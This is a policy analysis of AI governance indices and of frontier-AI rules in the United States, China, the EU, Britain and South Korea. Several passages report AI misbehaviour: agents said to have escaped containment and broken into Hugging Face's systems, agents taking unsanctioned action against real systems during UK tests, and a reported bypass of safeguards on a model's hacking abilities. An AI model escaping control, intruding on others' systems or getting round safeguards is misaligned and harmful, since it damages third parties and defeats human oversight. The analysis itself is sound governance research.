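| Location of sampled AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 17% |
| Location of AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 12% |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | About 7% or less |

Weighting countries by developers' headquarters instead of chip location gives a different result. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 to assign the compute used to train notable models to the countries associated with those models. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. Other countries have about 18 percent of the chips delivered since 2022. If all of them raised their governance scores from 0.2 to 0.8, a score weighted by chip location would rise by about 0.11, while one weighted by headquarters would barely change.

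The choice also affects the comparison between the leading states. With American and Chinese weights of 60 and 40 percent, the two futures in the earlier example both scored 0.6. With weights of 88 and 12 percent, based on where chips have gone since 2022, the future with stronger American rules scores 0.74 and the one with stronger Chinese rules scores 0.46. The new weights separate the two futures, but the total now depends mostly on the American score. In the second future, China could abolish all its rules and the total would fall only from 0.46 to 0.35.

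That may be far too small a change, because the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones despite China's much smaller share of compute. A weight of 12 percent would badly understate the importance of China's rules in preventing a disaster that a single dangerous model could cause.

A planner who scores the United States and China separately need not choose one set of weights, but still has to decide what each score covers. For rules on testing and release, each score should describe the state's authority over developers headquartered there. A Gulf state needs its own score only in scenarios where it has a frontier developer, or where enough training happens on its territory that cutting the power would make a difference.

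## What country rankings of AI governance measure

Several organisations publish indices that rate countries on AI governance. A planner who wants separate scores for the United States and China would save a lot of work by using one of these indices, but their rankings differ on which country is stronger, and they give little weight to how far a state constrains its frontier developers.

### What goes into the scores

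*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) rates 135 countries and territories from 0 to 100 on how well their governments protect people affected by AI. Researchers in each country filled in a survey about its laws, strategies and programmes. The index has five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within each dimension, AI policy counts for 60 percent, the work of civil society groups for 10 percent, and "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law for 30 percent. Countries lose between 4 and 10 percent of their total score if their governments have used AI in ways that threaten people's rights, such as mass surveillance.

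This design leaves little room for frontier AI. "Safety and security" is one of four policy indicators in the trust and safety dimension, so its weight in the total is

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.03

or 3 percent. A country's share of low-carbon energy has exactly the same weight. A government that replaced no AI safety policy at all with the best possible one would gain at most three points. That is reasonable in an index that covers everything from children's rights to the environment, but it makes the total a poor measure of rules on frontier developers.

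*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2025) rates 40 countries on 43 indicators. Zeng, Lu and their colleagues, based mainly at research institutes in Beijing, believe that governance should keep pace with technological development. The index therefore has one pillar for a country's AI research, infrastructure and industry, and three for governance.

Some of the governance indicators also have little to do with rules. Countries score higher on "governance environment" if they have had fewer AI incidents, and a country with little AI tends to have fewer. The middle-income countries in the index average 72 on that pillar and the high-income countries 71, even though the high-income countries average 58 on laws and other policy instruments and the middle-income countries 38. "Governance effectiveness" covers public trust in AI and how openly a country's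 developers share their models. Sharing models openly can help researchers find flaws, but it also makes a dangerous model harder for any government to control.

The Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights has the widest coverage. It uses 69 indicators to assess how well 195 governments can harness AI to benefit the public (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2025). The score covers access to compute and the maturity of the local AI industry, as well as policy and governance.

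The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), released in November, comes closest to what a planner needs. It assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI but gives no overall country scores.

| Index | Countries | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | 135 | Protection of people affected by AI | 27th | 42nd |
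| Zeng and colleagues | 40 | AI development and governance | 2nd | 1st |
| Iida and colleagues | 195 | Government's ability to use AI for public benefit | 1st | 8th |
| World Internet Conference | 24 | Preparedness for frontier AI risks | No rank | No rank |

### Reweighting the responsible AI index

The average score in the Global Index on Responsible AI is about 35. Norway leads with 75.26, the United States has 53.34 and China 43.58. If the United States and China get weights of 75 and 15 percent, their shares in the sample of AI supercomputers discussed earlier, and the world average gets the remaining 10 percent, the result is

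0.75 × 53.34 + 0.15 × 43.58 + 0.10 × 35 ≈ 50

The states that host most of the compute score about 15 points above the plain average. Chesterman's argument would suggest the reverse, since he expects the states with the most leverage over AI to be the least willing to regulate it. But the world average is low because developing countries in the index average only 27, while developed ones average 55. The United States scores slightly below the developed-country average.

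Other weights make little difference. Counting only the United States and China gives 48 with equal weights and 52 with weights of 88 and 12 percent. The planner's choice of which part of the index to use matters far more.

| | United States | China | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy (60%) | 51.08 | 50.90 | 71.20 |
| Civil society engagement (10%) | 48.05 | 33.27 | 42.94 |
| Enabling conditions (30%) | 72.99 | 48.51 | 94.14 |
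| Total before the penalty | 57.35 | 48.42 | 75.26 |
| Final score | 53.34 | 43.58 | 75.26 |

The United States and China score almost the same on AI policy. Of the 8.9 points between them before the penalty, 7.3 come from enabling conditions, such as the rule of law, consumer protection and access to public information. Those conditions may well affect whether a government applies its rules fairly. But the final scores would mislead a planner who took them as measures of AI rules, because they make American rules look much stronger than Chinese ones.

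The penalty also concerns governments rather than developers. Its size implies that the researchers found two categories of harmful government use in the United States and four in China. They found four in the Netherlands, which would have ranked first without the penalty, with a score of about 77. The penalty depends on the number of categories, not on how serious the abuses were. Adams and colleagues accept that it may also be larger for open countries, where abuses are easier to document.

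China scores 64.16 on the trust and safety dimension, and the United States scores 59.21. This dimension covers much more than the safety of AI models, including misinformation, data protection, consumer protection and a general measure of peace, so China's higher score is not evidence that it has stricter rules for frontier developers. Nigeria (63.45), the Kyrgyz Republic (61.53) and Pakistan (61.15) also score higher than the United States, though none of them is a leading state.

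The index also treats regional laws differently from local ones. Each of the 21 EU members it covers gets credit for the EU's AI Act, so the plain world average counts the same law 21 times. In other countries, the researchers counted only national or federal frameworks, which excludes American state laws. California's Senate Bill 53 therefore adds nothing to the American score, although it applies directly to frontier developers.

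A government scores higher if there is evidence that it has put a policy into practice, even if that evidence is only a training course. The researchers found courses or workshops in 70 countries and independent oversight bodies in only 28. A planner interested in enforcement would want to know whether a high score reflects training or oversight.

Even the most relevant indicators have two limits. Adams and colleagues do not assess the conduct of AI companies, so the index cannot show whether a rule has changed what a developer does. Their data also end on 30 September 2025, so a planner using the 2026 index at the end of 2026 would be relying on data more than a year old. China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, gained provisions on AI that took effect in January 2026, after the data end.

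### How far the rankings agree

If the indices all ranked countries in much the same way, a planner might accept any of them as a rough guide. In *Are we ready for AI?*, the economist Levy Yeyati (2025) tested this by calculating the correlations between different indices' scores. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line, and zero would mean that they have no linear relationship.

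The average correlation among five indices was 47 percent, and it fell to 33 percent after Levy Yeyati added AGILE and the responsible AI index. Correlations between individual pairs varied widely. Oxford Insights' scores had a correlation of 93 percent with the International Monetary Fund's measure of preparedness for AI. The responsible AI index had a correlation of −44 percent with a Stanford measure based largely on research and AI models.

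Much of this disagreement is harmless, because an index of start-ups and an index of human rights should give different results. The disagreement between the governance parts of the indices is more worrying. AGILE's scores for policy instruments correlated only 27 percent with the responsible AI index's scores for government frameworks, and 15 percent with Oxford Insights' scores for governance and ethics.

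Those low figures may partly reflect AGILE's choice of countries. All 40 have a national AI strategy, so AGILE leaves out many of the countries with the least AI policy. Indexes agree more easily when they include countries with almost no policy. The other two sets of governance scores cover many more countries, and the correlation between them was 76 percent. Agreement is harder when a planner is comparing two countries that both have extensive AI policies.

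The rankings disagree much more about China than about the United States.

| Country | Best rank | Worst rank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 5th | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 15th | 12 |
| Estonia | 2nd | 32nd | 30 |
| China | 1st | 32nd | 31 |
| India | 4th | 65th | 61 |

China ranked first of 40 countries in AGILE and 32nd of 138 in the responsible AI index. The second index covers more countries, which exaggerates the gap, but 32nd of 138 is still far from first. A planner could use AGILE to write a scenario in which China governs AI better than any other country, or the responsible AI index to write one in which 31 countries do better.

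Levy Yeyati used editions from 2023 to 2025, and some results have since changed a great deal. In the responsible AI index, the United States fell from 5th to 27th. China fell from 32nd to 42nd even though its score rose from 35.30 to 43.58. Its researchers reorganised the index between editions, so these changes are not good evidence that governance in either country became stronger or weaker.

Oxford Insights moved China from 23rd to 8th in a single year, but it also changed what its index is meant to measure. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence about China's capabilities. They think China should probably rank even higher, because limited access to information makes its progress hard to measure from outside.

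Even a change in rank with a clear political cause can reflect a very small difference in score. Zeng and colleagues explain that the United States lost first place in AGILE mainly because it had repealed a federal executive order on safe AI. China scored 70.1 points and the United States 69.9. A difference of 0.2 points on an index with 43 indicators would be a poor reason to treat one country as the stronger regulator in a scenario.

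Levy Yeyati also warns that governments may "invest for the index". One goal of Saudi Arabia's national strategy is to rank among the world's top 15 countries in AI. Anecdotal evidence suggests that several Latin American governments published strategies, often in English, to become more visible in rankings, even though they had almost no money to carry out those strategies. An index that gives credit for documents could therefore show governance improving while developers face no new constraints.

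### A frontier assessment without country scores

The World Internet Conference's assessment avoids some of these problems. It uses evidence up to 31 August 2026 and concentrates on frontier AI. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's law requires AI incidents to be reported. They used the answers to rate each country on 22 indicators, with five tiers from S (highest) to D (lowest).

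About two thirds of the 24 countries have "relatively stable arrangements" (tier S or A) for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40 percent have them for adversarial testing and safety audits, about a quarter for reporting incidents, and only about a fifth for controlling deployment, which includes the power to suspend or withdraw an AI system.

A fifth of 24 countries is about five, and the percentage would be the same whether those five included both leading states, only one of them or neither. A world average has the same problem.

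Dividing the results by income group still hides individual countries. The United States is one of 13 high-income countries in the sample, and China is one of eight upper-middle-income countries. If the United States fell from the top tier to the bottom on an indicator, the share of high-income countries with stable arrangements would drop by only about 8 percentage points.

The report's method excludes overall country scores, dimension scores and rankings. One chart shows each of the 24 countries on all 22 indicators, grouped by income and listed alphabetically. A planner can find separate American and Chinese results there, although the accompanying text does not compare the two countries. The World Internet Conference asks readers not to treat the assessment as a judgement on any country's capacity to govern AI.

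A tier can also conceal a lot about a country's laws and policies. To reach tier S in this area, a country must meet all six conditions, including mandatory duties for general-purpose or generative models and a decision against a specific AI product. Tier A is much easier to reach. A bill that has reached parliament and a single investigation into a chatbot would be enough, although a bill imposes no duties.

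A country can reach tier A on adversarial testing without any law if domestic institutions publish enough test results, which can include the reports that developers release with their models. This makes sense in an assessment of a whole country's preparedness, which covers businesses and researchers as well as government. It is less useful for measuring governance strength, because tests that companies are free to stop could give their host country a high score.

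### Why compute should stay out of the score

Prabhakar and colleagues leave each country's compute, economy and workforce out of its policy score and describe them alongside its policies. A government with its own computers can test models more easily than one that depends on foreign cloud companies. Access to computers affects what a government could do with a law, but does not show that the law exists or what it requires. Public records of private computing clusters are also incomplete, so adding them would make the score less reliable.

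There is another reason to keep compute out if a planner later weights countries by their share of it. Suppose an index gives equal weight to compute and rules. State A scores 100 for compute and 20 for rules, while state B scores 20 for compute and 100 for rules. Both have a total of 60. If A hosts 80 percent of frontier development, the share-weighted index is also 60. The share-weighted score for rules alone is

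0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 100 = 36

The combined index hides how weak the rules are where most AI development takes place. It would also rise if country A built more data centres without passing any laws. The same could happen with AGILE and the Oxford Insights index, because the size or quality of a country's AI sector counts towards their totals.

Prabhakar and colleagues cannot supply the missing scores either, because they have not yet applied their full method to any country. They only briefly illustrate how it would score legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5 out of 5, and Singapore's voluntary framework would get 2. Even a finished total would be too broad for a planner interested in frontier developers, because AI risk and safety is only one of five equally weighted categories.

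### What a measure of rules on frontier developers would need

A more useful measure would start by recording what the law requires of developers in each leading state. The most important duties are probably to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, report serious incidents and stop a release on a regulator's order. For each duty, the scorer would rate the four parts of governance strength separately.

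The existing projects offer several good practices, and their weaknesses suggest others:

- Set a cutoff date and list every law and document included, as Prabhakar and colleagues recommend. A later change in the score is then easier to trace to a change in the rules.
- Include state or provincial laws if they bind a frontier developer. A planner can then see how much of the American score would disappear if the federal government overrode California.
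- Record companies' voluntary commitments separately. They can reduce risk, but the state cannot rely on them in the same way as a legal duty.
- Look for inspections, orders and penalties. The World Internet Conference does this for some indicators and does not accept a new rule as proof that anyone has implemented it.
- Have at least two people score each state independently, and publish how often they agreed.

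Information about enforcement is harder to find in some countries than in others, so missing evidence needs care. The World Internet Conference answers "no" when its researchers find nothing, although it acknowledges that an arrangement may exist. Prabhakar and colleagues leave out any item that nobody can judge, average the rest and report how much they could score.

Suppose a state scores 80 for its written rules, 80 for legal force and 60 for the capacity to check, but nobody knows how well it enforces the rules. Its average is 55 if the missing score is treated as zero and about 73 if it is left out. Since enforcement could score anywhere from 0 to 100, the true average could be anywhere from 55 to 80. A planner should use the whole range, because the two ends might lead to different scenarios.

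Studying only the United States and China would take much less work than ranking the whole world. Adams and colleagues collected 68,138 data points, or about 500 for each country. At that rate, two countries would need only about 1,000, and all of them could be about frontier developers.

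## How rules on frontier developers differ between states

No published index separates a country's rules on frontier developers from everything else it does about AI, so a planner has to go to the laws themselves. A reasonable cutoff date is 30 November 2026, and five questions cover most of what matters:

- Does a binding duty deal with severe risks, such as mass casualties, major cyberattacks or loss of control over a model?
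- Does it apply during training and while the developer's own staff use the model, or only at release?
- Who checks that developers comply?
- What is the penalty?
- Has anyone enforced it?

A law that takes effect in 2027 earns nothing on that date, though it matters for scenarios set later.

### In the United States, California sets most of the binding rules

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Federal agencies rely on voluntary standards and older laws, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that states supply many of the binding rules. For frontier developers, the main one in force is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

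The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must also publish a report on a new frontier model's abilities and limits before releasing it. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the report must include the results of risk assessments and whether outside evaluators took part. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review. The summary covers risks from their internal use of models, including models that may never be released to the public.

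Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 requires too little because it only makes developers disclose their intentions. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the lighter approach, arguing that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be wrong, and that disclosure gives lawmakers the evidence to write better ones.

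SB 53 may be a sensible first law and still constrain developers only slightly, because a company that publishes an unambitious safety plan and follows it has probably complied. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, as McGuireWoods (2025) points out, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year.

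Two episodes in 2026 tested California's AI safety law. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Later that year, OpenAI agents escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's government said the intrusion fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026).

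Regulatory Oversight (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident in the legal definition. Three require a death, an injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but this counts only if it happens outside testing and makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. An agent could therefore break into another company without the developer having to report it.

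SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose an AI agent attacks three hospitals in separate incidents and 20 people die in each. The total is 60, but no single attack reaches the threshold. Schwab and colleagues summarise research by Gomez and others finding that the law has no way to add up related incidents. It also does not require developers to report near misses.

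New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares all three, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that each had become law by October.

| Law | Takes effect | Independent audits | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
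| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with safety frameworks from January 2028 | Every year from January 2028 | Same as New York |

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws a national standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three. The Illinois audits could matter more than the higher fines. Until 2028, none of the three laws requires an independent party to check whether a developer has followed its own plan. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York's dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

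Federal testing is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Agencies finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

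Another weakness of the order is that the director of the National Security Agency can both set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors because they take no money from the developers. Separately, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. These agreements cover most of the American frontier, but developers entered them voluntarily.

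Federal action could also weaken or override the three American state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). A draft bill in the House of Representatives would override state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If Congress overrode the frontier laws without replacing them, almost every binding safety duty on American frontier developers would disappear.

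### Eighteen days of export control

The most forceful American action of 2026 used export controls rather than a safety law. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that officials had heard of a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

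The Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June. It ended the export control on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown found no earlier case of the department treating an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

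The episode shows that the US government can halt access to a frontier model within hours without an AI safety law. But it is weak evidence of strong governance, because the order set no safety standard that another developer could have met in advance, and it depended on a few officials deciding to act. It is best recorded as an emergency power, separate from the regular duties. In a crisis scenario, this power could matter more than SB 53, but a planner should not assume the government will use it every time a developer releases a dangerous model.

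### China's strictest rules concern content

China imposed binding rules on its AI developers before the United States did, mainly to control the content their products show the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", prevent content such as calls to overthrow the state, and use lawful training data. If a service could shape public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities.

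Under technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, developers test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that 302 services had completed registration by the end of 2024. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it reported taking action against more than 3,500 AI products.

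Labelling rules followed in September 2025. They require providers to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. The labels help people recognise fake videos but do little to reduce the risk from a model that can design a pathogen.

China's policy documents address severe AI risks much more strongly than its binding rules do. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, expanded in a second edition in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. The Cybersecurity Law's new provisions on AI commit the state to better risk monitoring but do not specify which dangerous abilities developers should test for. The 2023 measures exempt research and any use that is not open to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without a security assessment.

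In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Like the American rule on remote access to chips, the draft would mainly limit who can obtain a technology, so it should not raise China's safety score.

### Europe has the broadest duties and a moving timetable

The EU's AI Act creates a category for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model falls into it by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can add smaller models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers outside the EU have the same duties if they sell a model there.

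CSIS compared the EU AI Act and its code of practice with six American state bills, including some that never became law. It found that the European system covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm. All the American bills still current define a catastrophe by large numbers of casualties or very high losses. The European rules also cover disruption to infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage.

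The EU AI Act covers a model's development when the company intends to put the model on the European market, but it mostly doesn't cover models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, without affecting people's rights. An American developer could therefore use its strongest system for research for a year without having to give the EU a risk assessment, while it would have to send California a summary every three months.

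The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, a fine could reach €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

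The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those developers until 2 August 2026. The four months since then are too short to judge enforcement. Anton Leicht, a critic of the Act whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and points to repeated delays in implementing the law.

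The latest of those delays came in Regulation 2026/1744, which revised the timetable for several duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Those duties are separate from the ones on general-purpose models. Lowering the EU's score for frontier safety because of the delay would be the same mistake as raising China's because of its labels.

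### Britain tests models and South Korea regulates them

Britain's AI Security Institute does some of the world's best-known government testing of frontier models. It tests models by agreement with their developers, and no law requires them to take part. In 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not passed any by the cutoff date. Existing regulators cover AI within their own sectors, such as finance or medicine.

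The institute's work produces evidence that is not collected under laws elsewhere. In July 2026 it published an account of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that it recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. But the institute cannot order a developer to fix the problem.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of systems above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also monitor safety incidents and report the results of this work to the science ministry, which can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would probably hurt a frontier developer less than the publicity. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the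 first year.

### Gulf states and middle powers

The Gulf states have concentrated on attracting AI companies and building data centres. The United Arab Emirates has a charter on developing and using AI, and Saudi Arabia has a set of ethical principles, but neither appears to have a binding law on severe risks from frontier models. A 2025 Saudi draft law would let foreign governments apply their own laws to data in certain Saudi data centres. This would make Saudi Arabia more attractive to foreign customers and leave more responsibility with their home states. The lack of binding law will matter more if the Gulf gains a large share of frontier training, because these governments have strong powers over buildings and electricity but have not stated any safety conditions for using those powers.

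Other middle powers have written many rules, but few apply to the companies that build models. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions cover what a person does with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so a regulator usually can't act until somebody misuses the system. About four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in every area from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only five have more than one in each. Kenya and Nigeria, however, have drafted some of the most demanding duties in the study for companies that provide models.

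### The five answers side by side

The answers fit on scales from 0 to 3. A higher value means a tighter constraint, but the distance between values has no fixed meaning, so adding or averaging the values would be wrong.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on severe risks | None | Voluntary or very general | Disclose plans or incidents | Assess and reduce the risks |
| Stages covered | None | Release only | Release and either training or internal use | All three |
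| Who checks | Developer alone | Government, by agreement or from developers' reports | Authority that can demand evidence | Authority that can also test the model and order changes |
| Penalty | None | Under $100,000 | Larger fixed fine | Share of turnover, or a ban |
| Enforcement | None | Public allegation or inquiry | Some orders or fines | Regular orders or fines |

The next table applies these scales to severe risks only, as of 30 November 2026.

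| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | **2** Publish plans, report incidents | **1** Voluntary framework | **3** Assess and reduce systemic risks | **1** Voluntary commitments | **3** Assess and reduce risks |
| Stages | **2** Release and internal use | **0** No specific duty | **2** Release and earlier development | **0** No specific duty | **2** Life of a system on offer |
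| Who checks | **1** State receives reports, federal tests are voluntary | **1** Official tests mostly concern content | **3** AI Office can test and order changes | **1** Institute tests by agreement | **2** Ministry can investigate |
| Penalty | **2** Up to $1 million per violation | **0** None specific to these risks | **3** Up to 3% of turnover | **0** None | **1** About $20,000 |
| Enforcement | **1** Disputed allegation against OpenAI | **0** No specific duty to enforce | **Unscored** Power to fine began in August | **0** No specific duty to enforce | **0** Fines on hold |

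No jurisdiction here scores a 3 for the stages covered, because none has binding safety duties for training, internal use and release together. California's rules address internal use, and the EU's address development. This gap is serious if the greatest danger comes from a model that escapes control before its developer releases it.

The EU and South Korea score highest on the duty itself, and neither is a leading state. This only partly supports Chesterman's observation that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, because the United States now has binding rules too, though state legislatures passed them against the federal government's wishes.

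The United States equals or beats China in every row, so its rules on severe risks are stronger however a planner weights the questions. The United States and South Korea are harder to compare, because South Korea leads on the duty and on checking, while the United States leads on penalties and enforcement. A planner would have to decide whether a good law with tiny fines is better than a modest one with larger fines.

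China looks entirely different if the same scales measure control of what AI products tell the public.

| | Severe risks | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | **1** Voluntary framework | **3** Prevent prohibited content |
| Stages | **0** No specific duty | **2** Training data and release |
| Who checks | **1** Official tests mostly concern content | **3** Regulator can test a service and block its launch |
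| Penalty | **0** None specific to these risks | **3** Suspension of the service |
| Enforcement | **0** No specific duty to enforce | **3** Hundreds of registrations, thousands of products removed |

A single score for China would fall somewhere in the middle and describe neither kind of rule. It also would not show whether the United States is regulating alone, because that depends on the rule. Only the United States has binding duties on its frontier developers for severe risks, while only China requires approval before a public launch.

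China's content system could become useful for safety. A regulator that already tests models before launch could add questions about pathogens or cyberattacks by changing a technical standard, which is much easier than creating a new agency. But these questions would mainly show whether a model refuses to answer. They would be a poor test of what a determined user could get from a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, as is true of many leading Chinese models. A planner could reasonably expect China to move faster than the United States once it decided to act, while still rating its current rules on severe risks low.

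The values for the United States depend heavily on California. Without the state laws, the value for duty would fall from 2 to 1, and those for stages covered and penalty would each fall from 2 to 0. The value for checking would stay at 1 because of the voluntary federal tests. By 2028, Illinois's auditors should provide the independent check that is now missing.

### Whether the leading states move together

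A single world score can hide differences between the leading states if they tighten and loosen their rules at different times. The table shows the main direction of policy in each year since November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject for governments.

| Year | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | **Tighter** Federal order calls for reports on the largest training runs | **Tighter** Generative AI measures | **Tighter** Negotiators agree on the AI Act |
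| 2024 | **Mixed** Federal order stays in force, but California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | **Tighter** Detailed security requirements | **Tighter** AI Act enters into force |
| 2025 | **Mixed** President Trump revokes the order, while California and New York pass laws | **Tighter** Labelling rules, changes to the Cybersecurity Law | **Mixed** Duties on general-purpose models begin, but the Commission proposes delays elsewhere |
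| 2026 | **Tighter** SB 53 takes effect, Illinois passes a law, Washington briefly restricts two models | **Tighter** Cybersecurity changes take effect, export controls proposed | **Mixed** Power to fine model developers begins, but high-risk duties slip |

If only federal policy counts as American policy, the United States and China moved in the same direction in two of the four years. They moved in opposite directions in 2025, when President Trump revoked an order that had called for reports on very large training runs. If only new binding laws count, the United States tightened its rules that year, and the two countries moved in the same direction in three of the four years.

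Sources disagree even about the direction of US federal policy in 2026. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the June order as a sharp change. CSIS thinks the administration is still firmly against regulation but made an exception when Anthropic's Mythos proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. China's entry for 2026 is also doubtful, because neither of its measures gives developers a new duty on severe risks.

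Four years would prove little even if every entry were certain. Suppose two governments each tighten their rules in three years out of four, at random and without any regard for each other. In any one year, the chance that both tighten or neither does is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

They would then match in at least three of four years about 52 percent of the time, and in all four about 15 percent. A match in all four years would therefore be only weak evidence of a connection.

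China's policy became tighter every year, so its number of matches with another country equals the number of years in which that country also tightened its rules. Readers cannot tell from that count whether either government was responding to the other.

Governments can also make similar moves because of a common cause. All three governments acted in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and could have done so without watching each other. In scenarios, a shared cause may work as well as imitation, since a large AI accident might push every leading state towards stricter rules. Those rules might still differ, as they did in 2023, when the American order dealt with dangerous abilities and the Chinese measures dealt mostly with public content.

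The evidence that governments copy one another is better for American states and the EU. New York and Illinois followed California's model closely. CSIS finds that the state bills and the European code share four basic measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. The comparison leaves out Chinese rules, so it cannot show whether the United States and China are converging.

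The record is short, but one clear example is enough to show that the leading countries can diverge. For most of 2025, the US federal government was removing safety requirements while China was adding rules for AI companies, and California's SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

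## What happened when one jurisdiction moved first

Governments have regulated AI at different speeds since 2023, which gives some evidence on whether a leading state can act alone without losing too much of its lead. The evidence is strongest on the size of the American lead. It is weaker on how much of that lead a safety rule would use up, and on whether strict rules spread to other countries or push development into them.

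### The American lead in months

The range of three to eight months that Prabhakar and colleagues cite comes from assessments available by mid-2026. Its upper end matches an estimate by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

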